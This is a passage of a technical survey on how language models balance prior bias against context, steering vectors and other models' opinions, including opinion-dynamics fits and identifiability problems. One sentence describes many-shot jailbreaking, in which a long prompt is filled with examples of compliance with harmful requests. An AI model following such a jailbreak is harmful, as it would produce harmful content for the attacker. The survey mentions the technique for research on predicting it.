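The scores so far do not use the model's internal states. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked inside models for the mechanism that determines whether they answer from context or prior knowledge. They gave models a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. Their measure, pair accuracy, counts an item as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,048 examples made it good at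 this task.

To find the layers that determine which source the model uses, the researchers ran the same item under both instructions and copied the attention outputs at the last token from one run to the other. Attention is the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens. Copying its outputs for layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the context became probable only after layer 24, which suggests that the middle layers determine the source and later layers retrieve the answer.

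They then used distributed alignment search to find a single direction $u$ of length 1 that carries this decision in the hidden state after layer 16. Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate by hand:

$$h' = h - (u^{\top}h)\,u + c\,u,$$

with $c = 6$ for following the context and $c = -6$ for prior knowledge. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every state, whereas this edit overwrites the coordinate. For the state (3, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, setting $c = 6$ raises the coordinate from 3.4 to 6 and gives (4.56, 4.08). Any other state would end up with the same coordinate, however strongly the prompt had leaned toward one source.

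With this edit, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked in related models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 73% without examples, much better than it did with written instructions. The base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, scored 0% on its own, but with ten worked examples in the prompt it scored higher with the edit than with instructions. The direction was relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because its weights were furthest from those of the model the direction came from.

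The direction does not transfer between model families, so Minder and colleagues had to repeat the search for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In both models, the same search found a single direction that works and carries over to other models in the family.

A direction found by optimising the output may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, a concern also raised in the dispute over distributed alignment search. In unedited runs, however, the gap between the average coordinates under the two instructions correlated at 0.91 with how well each version of the model did the task, which is evidence against that concern here. This correlation is across versions of the model, so it doesn't establish that the coordinate predicts which questions a context will override. The edit also worked better when the context stated the answer outright than when the model had to calculate with a false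 premise.

### Predicting sensitivity to irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tried to predict how susceptible a model is, on individual questions, to details that should have no influence. One of their physics problems asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct correctly answered 36 J for floor areas of 10, 20, 40 and 80 m², but the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 lower at 80 m² than at 10 m².

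The collection has 155 such problems in four versions each. Some add an irrelevant quantity, some add a quantity in the same units as the answer that belongs to a separate system, and a few restate a relevant quantity in other units. A computer algebra program checked that the correct answer $y$ is the same in all four. The sensitivity of a problem is the largest drop from the first version $x_1$,

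$$S = \max_{j = 2,3,4}\left[\log p(y \mid x_1) - \log p(y \mid x_j)\right],$$

and a problem counts as sensitive if $S$ is at least 0.5, which means that the probability falls by a factor of 1.65 or more. By this standard Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 problems and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 32 of the same 140, with only 25 in common. Sensitivity thus depends on the model as well as the problem. The largest drops for the same-units distractors occurred when the distractor nearly equalled the answer, such as 6.9 next to 6.928.

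The researchers trained a logistic regression on Qwen's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything, and tested it on problems left out of training. The table compares its AUC on 135 problems with that of other predictors:

| Predictor | Reads | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for whether the answer will be correct | Hidden states | 0.766 |
| Probe for sensitivity, layer 18 | Hidden states | 0.760 |
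| Uncertainty of the next token, fitted to the labels | Output probabilities | 0.727 |
| Comparison of the outputs for two versions | Outputs | 0.668 |
| Words in the prompt | Text | 0.651 |
| The model's written reasoning | Text | 0.599 |
| Another language model as judge | Text | 0.480 |

The probe clearly beats the text-only predictors, so the hidden state contains information about sensitivity that those predictors don't get from the wording. Its lead over next-token uncertainty is only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so 135 problems are too few to show which of the two predicts better. This comparison matters in practice because next-token uncertainty can be measured without access to hidden states.

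The probe may partly detect difficult problems, since a probe for correctness does just as well. But the AUC was still 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the score that correctness explains. The AUC of 0.760 uses the average hidden state over all four versions and comes from the best of 28 layers. A probe that reads a single version reached 0.747. For 71% of the held-out problems, the training data contained problems from the same group of templates. When the researchers held out a whole field of physics, the AUC was 0.750, which was not significantly better than with shuffled labels (p = 0.37). The probe therefore predicts sensitivity for problems like those it has seen, but these results don't show that it works on new kinds of problems.

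Detecting sensitivity again did not guarantee control over it. Adding the probe's direction to Qwen's hidden states made stable problems more sensitive, but only 37% of them crossed the threshold. Disabling four attention heads (small units within one layer's attention) removed the drop on 20 strongly sensitive problems and often reversed it. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama.

### Examples and steering on one scale

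Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fit bias, steering and context in a single equation for the log-odds:

$$m(\alpha, N) = b + s\,\alpha + \gamma N^{k}.$$

$N$ is the number of examples in the prompt that show the target behaviour. (The paper writes $a$ for $s$, $m$ for the steering strength $\alpha$, and $1-\alpha$ for $k$.) Four constants describe one model with one vector and one behaviour. The bias strength $b$, here measured without examples, and the susceptibility $s$ mean the same as in the straight line for steering. The other two describe the effect of the examples:

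- $\gamma$ is what the first example adds.
- $k$ sets how quickly further examples lose value. At $k = 1$ every example counts the same, and at $k = 0.5$ it takes four times as many examples to double the effect.

The equation comes from Bayes' rule, which says that the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. The hypothesis here is that the model should behave like a certain persona. If every matching example were equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier studies had found that the improvement in a model's predictions follows a power law instead, with the contribution of the $n$-th example falling roughly as $A\,n^{-r}$. Adding these up gives

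$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-r} \approx \frac{A}{1-r}\,N^{1-r},$$

so $\gamma = A/(1-r)$ and $k = 1-r$. The steering term assumes that the model represents the persona along one direction, so that a push along it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt says. The paper interprets this as a change in the model's prior belief. The data can't confirm that label, because a sum is the same whether one counts $s\alpha$ as prior belief or as evidence.

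Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the target behaviour becomes as probable as its opposite:

$$N^{*}(\alpha) = \left[-\frac{b + s\,\alpha}{\gamma}\right]^{1/k}.$$

This applies as long as $b + s\alpha$ is negative; otherwise the model already favours the target. Take invented values of $b = -4$, $s = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 0.5$:

| Steering strength | Crossover point | Log-odds after 9 examples | Probability of target after 9 examples |
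|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25 | −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 16 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 73% |

Here the first unit of steering replaces seven examples (16 − 9) and the second replaces five (9 − 4). The effect of one more example is about $\gamma k N^{k-1}$, which falls as examples are added. So even in this model, susceptibility to context depends on how many examples the prompt already contains, while susceptibility to the vector is a single number. The exponent $1/k$ also magnifies errors. At $k = 0.5$, overestimating the remaining lean by 10% makes the crossover point 21% too high.

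Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used five personas that such models normally reject, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each yes-or-no question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. For each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 context lengths, ranging from 0 to 128 examples, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. To test predictions, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time.

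| Held-out correlation between prediction and measurement | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the persona's answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Crossover point | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The equation also worked well for Llama 3.1 70B (correlation 0.98) and for a task with swapped sentiment labels (0.96), but less well for personas that models already tend to accept (0.87).

The equation fits the 725 averages well with only four constants. The correlation of 0.97 doesn't measure the typical error in the number of examples, though, because it would stay the same if every predicted crossover point were doubled. Most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the fit included every context length. The test therefore shows that the equation can fill gaps in steering strength, but not that it can extrapolate from short prompts to long ones. Such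 extrapolation would be useful for predicting the effect of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the model complying with harmful requests.

### Where additivity should fail

The central claim is that the effects of steering and examples on the log-odds add up, so a unit of steering changes the log-odds by the same amount after 2 examples as after 100. A direct test would add a term $\delta\,\alpha N^{k}$ to the equation and check whether $\delta$ differs from zero. High correlations between probabilities are weak evidence for additivity, because near 0% and 100% even large differences in log-odds barely change the probability.

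Additivity fails at high steering strengths, where the response is no longer linear. Bigelow and colleagues found that the answers then approach 50% even after many examples, whereas the equation predicts that the examples would still have an effect. The usable range of steering strengths for Llama was about −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two.

Averaging over prompts can make additivity fail in the measured curve even if it holds for every prompt. Suppose half the prompts have log-odds of −3 and half have 3, and steering adds exactly 1 to each. The average probability rises from 50% to 55%, so its log-odds rise by only 0.2. If the prompts start at −9 and −3 instead, the log-odds of the average rise by 0.96. A researcher who fits only averages would conclude that steering is almost five times as strong in the second case. The fitted $s$ and $\gamma$ describe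 a population of prompts and can be well below the susceptibility of any single prompt.

The steering direction may depend on the context. When Bigelow and colleagues built vectors from prompts that contained examples, their cosine similarity to the vector built without examples dropped abruptly after the first example. When scaled to the same norm, vectors from longer prompts also had a weaker effect. If the model represents a persona differently when the prompt contains examples, a fixed vector should have a different $s$ in short and long prompts.

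The order of the examples poses another problem. All examples in the persona tests supported the target. For mixed prompts, the paper's derivation gives an evidence term of $\gamma N^{k-1}(N_{+}-N_{-})$, where $N_{+}$ examples support the target and $N_{-}$ oppose it. With $k = 0.5$, nine supporting examples and one opposing example give $2.5\gamma$ wherever the opposing example appears. Nguyen and colleagues found that the position of a single contrary review matters, so a term that only counts examples can't be right for that task.

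The additive equation should fail most clearly for the direction that Minder and colleagues found. Pushing along this direction changes how much the context counts without favouring any particular answer, so it should act on $\gamma$ and leave $b$ largely alone. The push should hardly change the answer to the question about the capital of France when there is no context, but it decides between "Paris" and "London" when the prompt contains the false statement. The additive equation would therefore give an $s$ near zero in the first case and a large one in the second.

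## How are bias and influence told apart when models talk to each other?

When language models discuss a question, each model's message becomes part of the next model's context. If two models start on opposite sides and end up agreeing, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have returned to the answer they would have given without discussion. The final answers can be the same in both cases, so researchers track opinions from round to round and fit equations with separate terms for influence and bias.

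### The update rule

The equations come from sociology, where researchers devised them for groups of people. An opinion is a number, for example from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A general version is

$$x_i(t+1) = w_{\text{self}}\,x_i(t) + w_{\text{others}}\,\bar x_i(t) + w_{\text{start}}\,x_i(0) + w_{\text{innate}}\,p.$$

Speaker $i$'s next opinion is a weighted average of its current opinion $x_i(t)$, the average opinion $\bar x_i(t)$ of the speakers it hears, its starting opinion $x_i(0)$, and an innate opinion $p$ that it tends to return to. With only the first two terms, this is the DeGroot model of 1974, in which a connected group normally reaches consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen added the starting opinion in 1990 to describe stubborn people. The innate opinion matters especially for copies of one model, because they all share it.

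The weight $w_{\text{others}}$ is the susceptibility, or plasticity coefficient. The weight $w_{\text{innate}}$ serves as the bias strength, setting how strongly the model returns to its innate opinion, and $p$ sets where that opinion lies. Both are on the opinion scale, not in log-odds.

Suppose a speaker's opinion started at −0.5 and is now 0, the other speakers' opinions average 0.4, and the speaker's innate opinion is 0.6. With weights of 0.6 (self), 0.1 (others), 0.05 (start) and 0.25 (innate), its next opinion is 0 + 0.04 − 0.025 + 0.15 = 0.165. The speaker has moved toward the others, but mostly because its innate opinion lies on the same side.

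The final average of a group can't separate the two causes. If all speakers are equally influential, the exchange moves opinions between them without changing their average, which settles at

$$m^{*} = \frac{w_{\text{start}}\,m_0 + w_{\text{innate}}\,p}{w_{\text{start}} + w_{\text{innate}}},$$

where $m_0$ is the starting average. The weight of the others has dropped out. With the weights above, the final average is one sixth $m_0$ and five sixths $p$, however much the speakers influence one another.

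### Two speakers and three biases

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) studied pairs of speakers on twelve topics, from vaccination to pizza and sushi. A short monologue in the prompt gave each speaker an opinion between −2 and 2. The pair then exchanged arguments for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both speakers to rate a statement and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. They kept this question out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later rounds.

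They modelled each change of opinion as

$$\Delta x_i = w_{\text{others}}(x_j - x_i) + w_{\text{topic}}(p - x_i) + w_{\text{agree}}(2 - x_i) + w_{\text{first}}(x_1(0) - x_i),$$

plus random noise. The topic bias is the pull toward the innate opinion. The agreement bias is a tendency to agree with any statement. The last term, which applies only to the second speaker, is a pull toward the first speaker's opening opinion. All four effects can fade over the rounds.

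The researchers used each statement and its negation to distinguish the topic bias from the agreement bias. A model that considers vaccinations necessary should reject the statement that they are not, whereas a model that tends to agree with any statement will accept both. The researchers estimated each strength by Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values. When they tested the method on artificial data with known strengths, it recovered them.

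The topic bias alone explained more of the opinion changes than any other single effect in all six models. Interaction came second in most of them. In GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the estimated effect of interaction tended to exceed that of the topic bias, but these models changed their opinions least. Their biases were small, so interaction made up a larger share of a small total. The agreement bias was strong in Llama 3.1 8B, negative in Qwen 2.5 7B and close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok. The pull toward the first speaker's opinion explained little.

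The researchers also measured each speaker's uncertainty, using the entropy of its ratings. More uncertain speakers had more variable changes of opinion, with correlations from 0.38 in Llama to 0.95 in Qwen. Brockers and colleagues read this as a sign of susceptibility, but a speaker's opinion can change more variably without moving toward the other speaker's.

To test whether the fitted topic bias reflects something the model has learned, researchers fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral 8x7B on Telegram messages about climate change. Each version was trained on 725 messages that expressed one of the five levels of agreement. The fitted innate opinions rose in the same order as the opinions in the training messages. Of all the models, only the version trained on strong disagreement had a negative innate opinion. Interaction also tended to be stronger in the fine-tuned versions than in the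 original Mixtral.

This supports the interpretation of the topic bias, but the prompt may explain part of the result. The prompt gave each fine-tuned version the same opinion as its training messages, and the analysis fitted a separate innate opinion for each starting opinion. A model that only kept the opinion from its prompt would therefore also seem to have a matching innate opinion. The original Mixtral showed a weaker version of the same pattern without fine-tuning, so only the difference between the original and fine-tuned versions is evidence about training. The test covered one model and one topic.

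### Groups of thirty

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted the full update rule to networks of 30 copies of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3. Each copy received a starting opinion, read a random selection of its neighbours' posts and wrote its own. A separate language model turned each post into a number by comparing it with one text for the position and one against it. The researchers then chose the weights that best predicted the next opinions and tested them on other discussions.

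Adding the innate opinion to the rule reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% in Llama and 56% to 66% in Qwen. In Gemma it helped on two topics and slightly increased the error on climate change. Adding the starting opinion made almost no difference. The fitted values were:

| Model and topic | Weight of others | Weight of starting opinion | Weight of innate opinion | Innate opinion |
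|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, climate | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, gun control | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, vaccines | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Llama, climate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Llama, gun control | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama, vaccines | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, climate | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, gun control | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
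| Qwen, vaccines | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The remaining weight, 0.60 to 0.70, goes to the speaker's current opinion and depends on the length of a time step. A speaker that doesn't post during a step keeps its old opinion, so shorter steps raise the self weight and lower the other weights. An innate weight of 0.3 per step also compounds to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 over two steps.

The ratio between the weight of others and the innate weight depends less on the time step. On gun control, it was about 0.01 for Llama and 0.96 for Gemma, but on vaccines it was only 0.04 for Gemma. So even within one study, the same model's plasticity varied by topic.

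The researchers also tested homophily, the tendency to listen more to like-minded speakers. They multiplied each neighbour's influence by $e^{-\gamma|x_i - x_j|}$, where a larger $\gamma$ means stronger homophily. In the cases they plotted, the error changed by about a percent at most over the whole range of $\gamma$. The best value for Llama was 0 on two topics and 75 on vaccines, the highest value they tried. The data therefore give little information about how strong homophily is.

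Probine and colleagues warn against treating the innate opinion as a trait of the model, because it may also include effects of the prompt, habits of wording and errors in scoring the posts. For example, if the scoring model rated every post 0.2 too high, the fitted innate opinion would also be 0.2 too high.

### Changing what a neighbour says

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) changed one neighbour's stated opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and measured the model's response. This tests influence directly, whereas fitting weights to a finished discussion means inferring causes from opinions that changed together. The coupling gain is the slope of the model's new opinion against the neighbour's. A gain of 0.43 means that raising the neighbour's number from 20 to 80 raises the model's answer by about 26 points. A constant pull toward an innate opinion affects the level of the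 answers but not this slope.

The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. The 95% intervals were less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

But the gain also captures influence that isn't social. In a control experiment, an impersonal number in the prompt moved DeepSeek and Claude about as much as a neighbour's opinion did (0.50 against 0.47 for DeepSeek, and 0.09 against 0.11 for Claude). The gain changed too when the neighbour gave an argument in words, rising to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and falling to 0.27 for DeepSeek.

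The gain for a single neighbour was also a poor guide to group discussions. Yang measured how far a group's written messages pulled each model, then ran discussions among six copies of it. The pull was about 0.2 for Claude and GPT-5.5, and the copies' opinions converged. It was at most 0.01 for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, and the copies' opinions stayed far apart. DeepSeek had the highest gain with one neighbour, but a group hardly moved it. Across sixteen models, the group pull correlated with the final spread of opinions at −0.70, so copies of models that were pulled more by a group generally ended closer together. The single-neighbour gain was negatively related to the group pull in the fifteen models that had both measurements, but the evidence for this was weaker, with a p-value of 0.07.

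### Starting the group somewhere else

Yang also developed a test of whether a consensus comes from the discussion or from the model's innate opinion. The researcher starts groups at different average opinions and plots the final average against the starting one. The slope is 1 if the speakers average their opinions, and 0 if they all return to an innate opinion regardless of where they started. The test also measures the average shift from start to finish, which Yang calls the bias.

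On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, the slope was close to 1 and the shift was small in all four models tested. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude models started at an average of about 48 and moved down 46 points, ending close to the rating of 2 that Claude gave when asked alone. Gemini groups hardly moved on average, even on this claim. Chuang and colleagues reported in 2023 that groups of models converge on the scientific consensus. Yang's results suggest that whether they do depends on the claim and the model.

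A pull toward 0 could occur just because 0 is the end of the scale, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle. Groups judging how much of the Earth's surface is water started at 15 or 90. Qwen groups ended near 71 from both starting points, with a slope of 0.00. DeepSeek groups stayed near their starting average, with a slope of 1.01.

Under the update rule, the slope in this test is $w_{\text{start}}/(w_{\text{start}} + w_{\text{innate}})$ once opinions have settled. It therefore compares attachment to the starting opinion with attachment to the innate one, and doesn't measure influence. Speakers that don't influence one another and keep their starting opinions also give a slope of 1, so the researcher must check separately that opinions have converged. If the starting opinion has no weight, the slope after $T$ rounds is $(1 - w_{\text{innate}})^T$. With an innate weight of 0.25,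 it falls from 0.75 after one round to 0.32 after four, so the result also depends on how long the discussion lasts.

The weights Probine and colleagues fitted imply slopes between 0 and 0.12, even for gun control, but Yang found slopes near 1 on debatable topics. The studies used different models and topics, and one scored written posts while the other asked for numbers. Nobody has run both methods on the same discussions, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

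### Why the coefficients can't be ranked together

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher susceptibility in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. They had groups of five identical models discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, and scored each message for how positive it was. They chose a fictional topic to limit the effect of existing knowledge. The average fitted susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large.

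The rule includes no innate opinion. Its susceptibility is the total weight of everything except the starting opinion, including the speaker's own current opinion, so these numbers don't mean that the models took 82% to 98% of their next opinion from others. By the same definition, Llama on gun control in the network study would score 0.67, although the weight of its neighbours was only 0.004.

Removing the speaker's own share also moves DeepSeek V3 from second lowest of the five models to highest. Multiplying He and colleagues' average susceptibilities by the average share that went to other speakers gives about 0.75 for DeepSeek V3, 0.71 for Mistral Large and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. The prompt told the models to combine others' messages with their previous opinions, which probably led them to give others' messages more weight.

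| Study and quantity | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probine and colleagues, weight of others | 0.00 to 0.17 | Pull of neighbours' posts per time step, with an innate opinion in the rule |
| He and colleagues, susceptibility | 0.82 to 0.98 | Weight of all current opinions, including the speaker's own, with no innate opinion |
| Yang, coupling gain | 0.15 to 0.43 | Response to one neighbour's number in a single update |

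A model with a susceptibility of 0.82 in one study therefore isn't about twice as easy to influence as one with a coupling gain of 0.43 in another. The interaction strengths from the two-speaker study aren't comparable with these values either, because Brockers and colleagues compared them in units that depend on how far opinions differed and changed. Even within one study, leaving a term out of the rule can shift that term's effect to another weight.

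### Political plasticity

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) use "plasticity" in yet another sense in *Political Plasticity*. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom, and defined plasticity as the number of "yes" answers after a left-wing context minus the number after a right-wing one. No models talked to each other, but the context stood in for another speaker.

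System prompts that assigned a political role or listed political positions had little or inconsistent effect on most models. Adding example political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers to the user's message worked better. The questions were worded so that neither side always answered "yes". Four examples produced clear shifts, mainly on economic freedom, and more examples produced larger shifts.

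The researchers then reversed the questions, so that "yes" now meant less freedom. A model that had adopted a political position should have reversed its answers too. Most models instead shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected, and more strongly than before. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the models may have met similar questionnaires in training. Alternatively, the context may have changed how readily a model says "yes". Suppose a model says "yes" to 60 questions after left-wing examples and 40 after right-wing ones, whichever way the questions are worded. The original questionnaire would then show a political shift of 20 answers, and the reversed one would show an equal shift in the wrong direction.

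In a final experiment, the researchers mixed original and reversed questions, which cancels a general tendency to say "yes". They tested mostly larger models, in six languages. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted on both kinds of freedom in every language. Most other models shifted little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted at all in English. According to the paper's abstract, newer frontier models in general adapt reliably, but this experiment supports that claim only for the two small GPT-5 models.

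The number of changed answers also depends on how undecided a model was at first. This could explain why Gemma 2 2B changed many answers even though its average probability of saying "yes" changed little.

### What hidden states add

All these coefficients come from the models' outputs. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, instead examined the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B while it played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to transfer to another. Ma varied the player's gender and age in the prompt, as well as whether the game allowed only giving or also taking, and whether the players would meet afterwards.

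Of 1,000 decisions, 571 passed an arithmetic check. The player gave nothing in 35% of these and half in 65%. Restricting the player to giving raised the log-odds of a transfer by 1.06, and a future meeting raised them by 0.82. A female persona raised them by 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

Ma calculated a difference-of-means vector for each of these variables and removed its overlap with the others. To steer the decision, he then kept only the part of the gender vector that lay along a "decision vector", the mean difference between giving $10 and giving nothing. He added this part to the hidden states at 31 layers and 61 strengths, running 1,000 games for each combination of layer and strength.

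Gender had a significant effect in 320 of the 1,891 combinations, and in 315 of those the female persona gave more often. But the size of the effect barely correlated with steering strength (below 0.05), and the effect was usually positive even when Ma subtracted the vector. Ma concludes that steering can substantially change how gender relates to the decision, and attributes the lack of a clear pattern to complex interactions inside the model.

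Chance is a simpler explanation. The original gender effect was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the true effect is 0.21, about a fifth of repeated experiments would show a significant effect even without steering, and it would nearly always be positive. The observed share was 17%.

The choice of vector may also explain the result. The part of the gender vector that lies along the decision vector is a scaled copy of the decision vector. Adding it for both male and female personas should change how often both give, which is a change in bias. The added vector would change the effect of gender only if it differed between the personas or altered how later layers use gender.

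None of these studies shows whether a fitted innate opinion, or the fitted weight a model gives to others' opinions, corresponds to anything measurable inside the model. Ma's study measures how a persona and a situation appear in the hidden states, but it involves no discussion between models and fits no opinion weights. The discussion studies fit weights without examining hidden states.

Any such link would probably have to start from the prompt. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which followed groups of models over ten rounds, suggests that the influence between them depends only on the current prompt, with no opinion stored between rounds. On this view, the self weight reflects the model rereading its earlier messages. A researcher could change only a neighbour's message in the prompt, then test whether the resulting shift along an opinion direction in the hidden state predicts the coupling gain.

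## Why are estimates of bias strength and plasticity unreliable?

Comparing a coupling gain with a shift in the hidden states makes sense only if both numbers measure what they are supposed to measure. Several kinds of error can prevent this, and collecting more of the same data doesn't reduce most of them.

### Scale

The steering strength $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without the vector's length, and even the two together don't determine how much steering is applied if the method changes it during generation. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), steering is strongest at the first token and then fades, because constant steering can make a model keep repeating one word. The method also rescales each steered hidden state to its original length. A strength of 2 is therefore a different intervention under this method than under constant steering.

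Measuring changes in percentage points also distorts an estimate, because the size of the change depends on the model's bias as well as its susceptibility. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 5% only to 12.5%. Converting to log-odds solves this if the researcher can read the probabilities from the model, but if they have to count sampled answers, the conversion magnifies random variation when the target answer is rare. With 100 answers per condition, going from one target answer to two changes the log-odds by 0.7, while going from 50 to 51 changes them by 0.04. Estimating bias strength therefore takes many more samples for a rare behaviour than for a common one.

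### Influence and bias in the same movement

Suppose a model's opinion moves from 0 to 0.4 after it reads a message from a speaker at 1, and suppose the model's innate opinion is also 1. With only these two pulls, the update rule gives the change as

$$\Delta x = w_{\text{others}}(x_j - x) + w_{\text{innate}}(p - x).$$

Both brackets equal 1, so the data show only that the two weights add up to 0.4. An influence weight of 0.3 and an innate weight of 0.1 fit as well as an influence weight of 0.1 and an innate weight of 0.3. Repeating the same exchange wouldn't distinguish the two pairs, but moving the speaker to −1 would, because the first pair then predicts a new opinion of −0.2 and the second predicts +0.2.

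In practice the researcher doesn't know the innate opinion $p$ either. If the model moves to 0.4 in one exchange and to −0.2 in the other, the influence weight must be 0.3. But an innate weight of 0.1 with an innate opinion of 1 fits these results as well as an innate weight of 0.2 with an innate opinion of 0.5. A third exchange, in which the model starts at 0.5 and the speaker at 1, separates the two cases only slightly, with predicted opinions of 0.70 and 0.65.

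Ordinary discussions between copies of one model rarely separate the pull of the others from the innate pull, since the copies share an innate opinion and tend to drift toward it together. If the two pulls have a correlation of 0.95 in the data, the standard errors of both weights are about 3.2 times as large as they would be if the pulls were uncorrelated. Experimenters can fix this by choosing the speakers' opinions to fall on both sides of the model's own.

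The starting opinion causes a similar problem. It equals the current opinion in the first round, so only later rounds can separate their weights. The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives current opinions a total weight of $\lambda$, the susceptibility, and the starting opinion a weight of $1-\lambda$, in the notation of *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020). At $\lambda = 1$ it becomes the DeGroot model, so it can fit any discussion at least as well as DeGroot does. He et al. report that the opinions of Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 agents are consistent with both models. A good fit to the Friedkin–Johnsen model is therefore not evidence that the starting opinion still has any influence.

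Sociologists sometimes assume how much weight a speaker gives its own current opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes a "coupling condition", which sets that weight within the average equal to $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the speaker's susceptibility. With a susceptibility of 0.7, 49% of the next opinion comes from others, 21% from the speaker's current opinion and 30% from its starting opinion. This is convenient because one number fixes all three weights, but nobody has measured the split.

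Errors in scoring can even produce an innate pull that doesn't exist. Imagine a large group of speakers who never change their opinions. The opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a language model that scores the messages adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. A regression of each speaker's second score on the first has the slope

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.8.$$

This looks like a self weight of 0.8 and an innate weight of 0.2, with the innate opinion at the group's average. The researcher can score several rewordings of each message to estimate the size of the errors and correct for them.

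### Identifiability in opinion models

*Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) studies such problems formally. A parameter is structurally identifiable if ideal data would fix its value, and practically identifiable if limited, noisy data can do so. The weights 0.3 and 0.1 are not structurally identifiable as long as the speaker stays at 1. The choice between predictions of 0.70 and 0.65 is structurally identifiable but may not be practically identifiable.

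In the bounded confidence model, two randomly chosen speakers meet. If their opinions differ by no more than a limit $\varepsilon$, each moves toward the other by a share $\mu$ of the difference, so $\mu$ acts as a plasticity coefficient. Otherwise, neither opinion changes. The researchers replaced the sharp limit with a gradual one, simulated discussions with known values of $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$, and tried to recover these values from the starting opinions and a record of which meetings had changed opinions. They did not use the later opinions.

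The error in the estimate of $\varepsilon$ was small when $\mu$ was known, and it shrank as the discussions got longer. The estimate of $\mu$ stayed about 10% to 15% too high when $\varepsilon$ was known. Borile and colleagues suggest this is because only successful meetings carry information about $\mu$, and these are more common when opinions converge quickly. When they estimated both parameters together, for some true values a whole line of combinations (a "flat valley") fit the data almost equally well.

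The 10% to 15% error doesn't carry over directly to language models, because researchers usually score models' opinions after every round. If those scores were exact, a single successful meeting would be enough to calculate $\mu$. The flat valley is more relevant, since it can arise whenever two parameters compensate for each other or one hardly affects the fit, as with the homophily constant that Probine and colleagues fitted to networks of models.

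A researcher can look for a flat valley in the error by fixing one weight at a series of values, refitting the other weights each time and plotting the error. If the curve is flat, the data don't determine that weight, however precise the best-fitting value looks. The researcher can also simulate discussions from the fitted rule and check whether the same procedure recovers the weights.

### Many vectors with nearly the same effect

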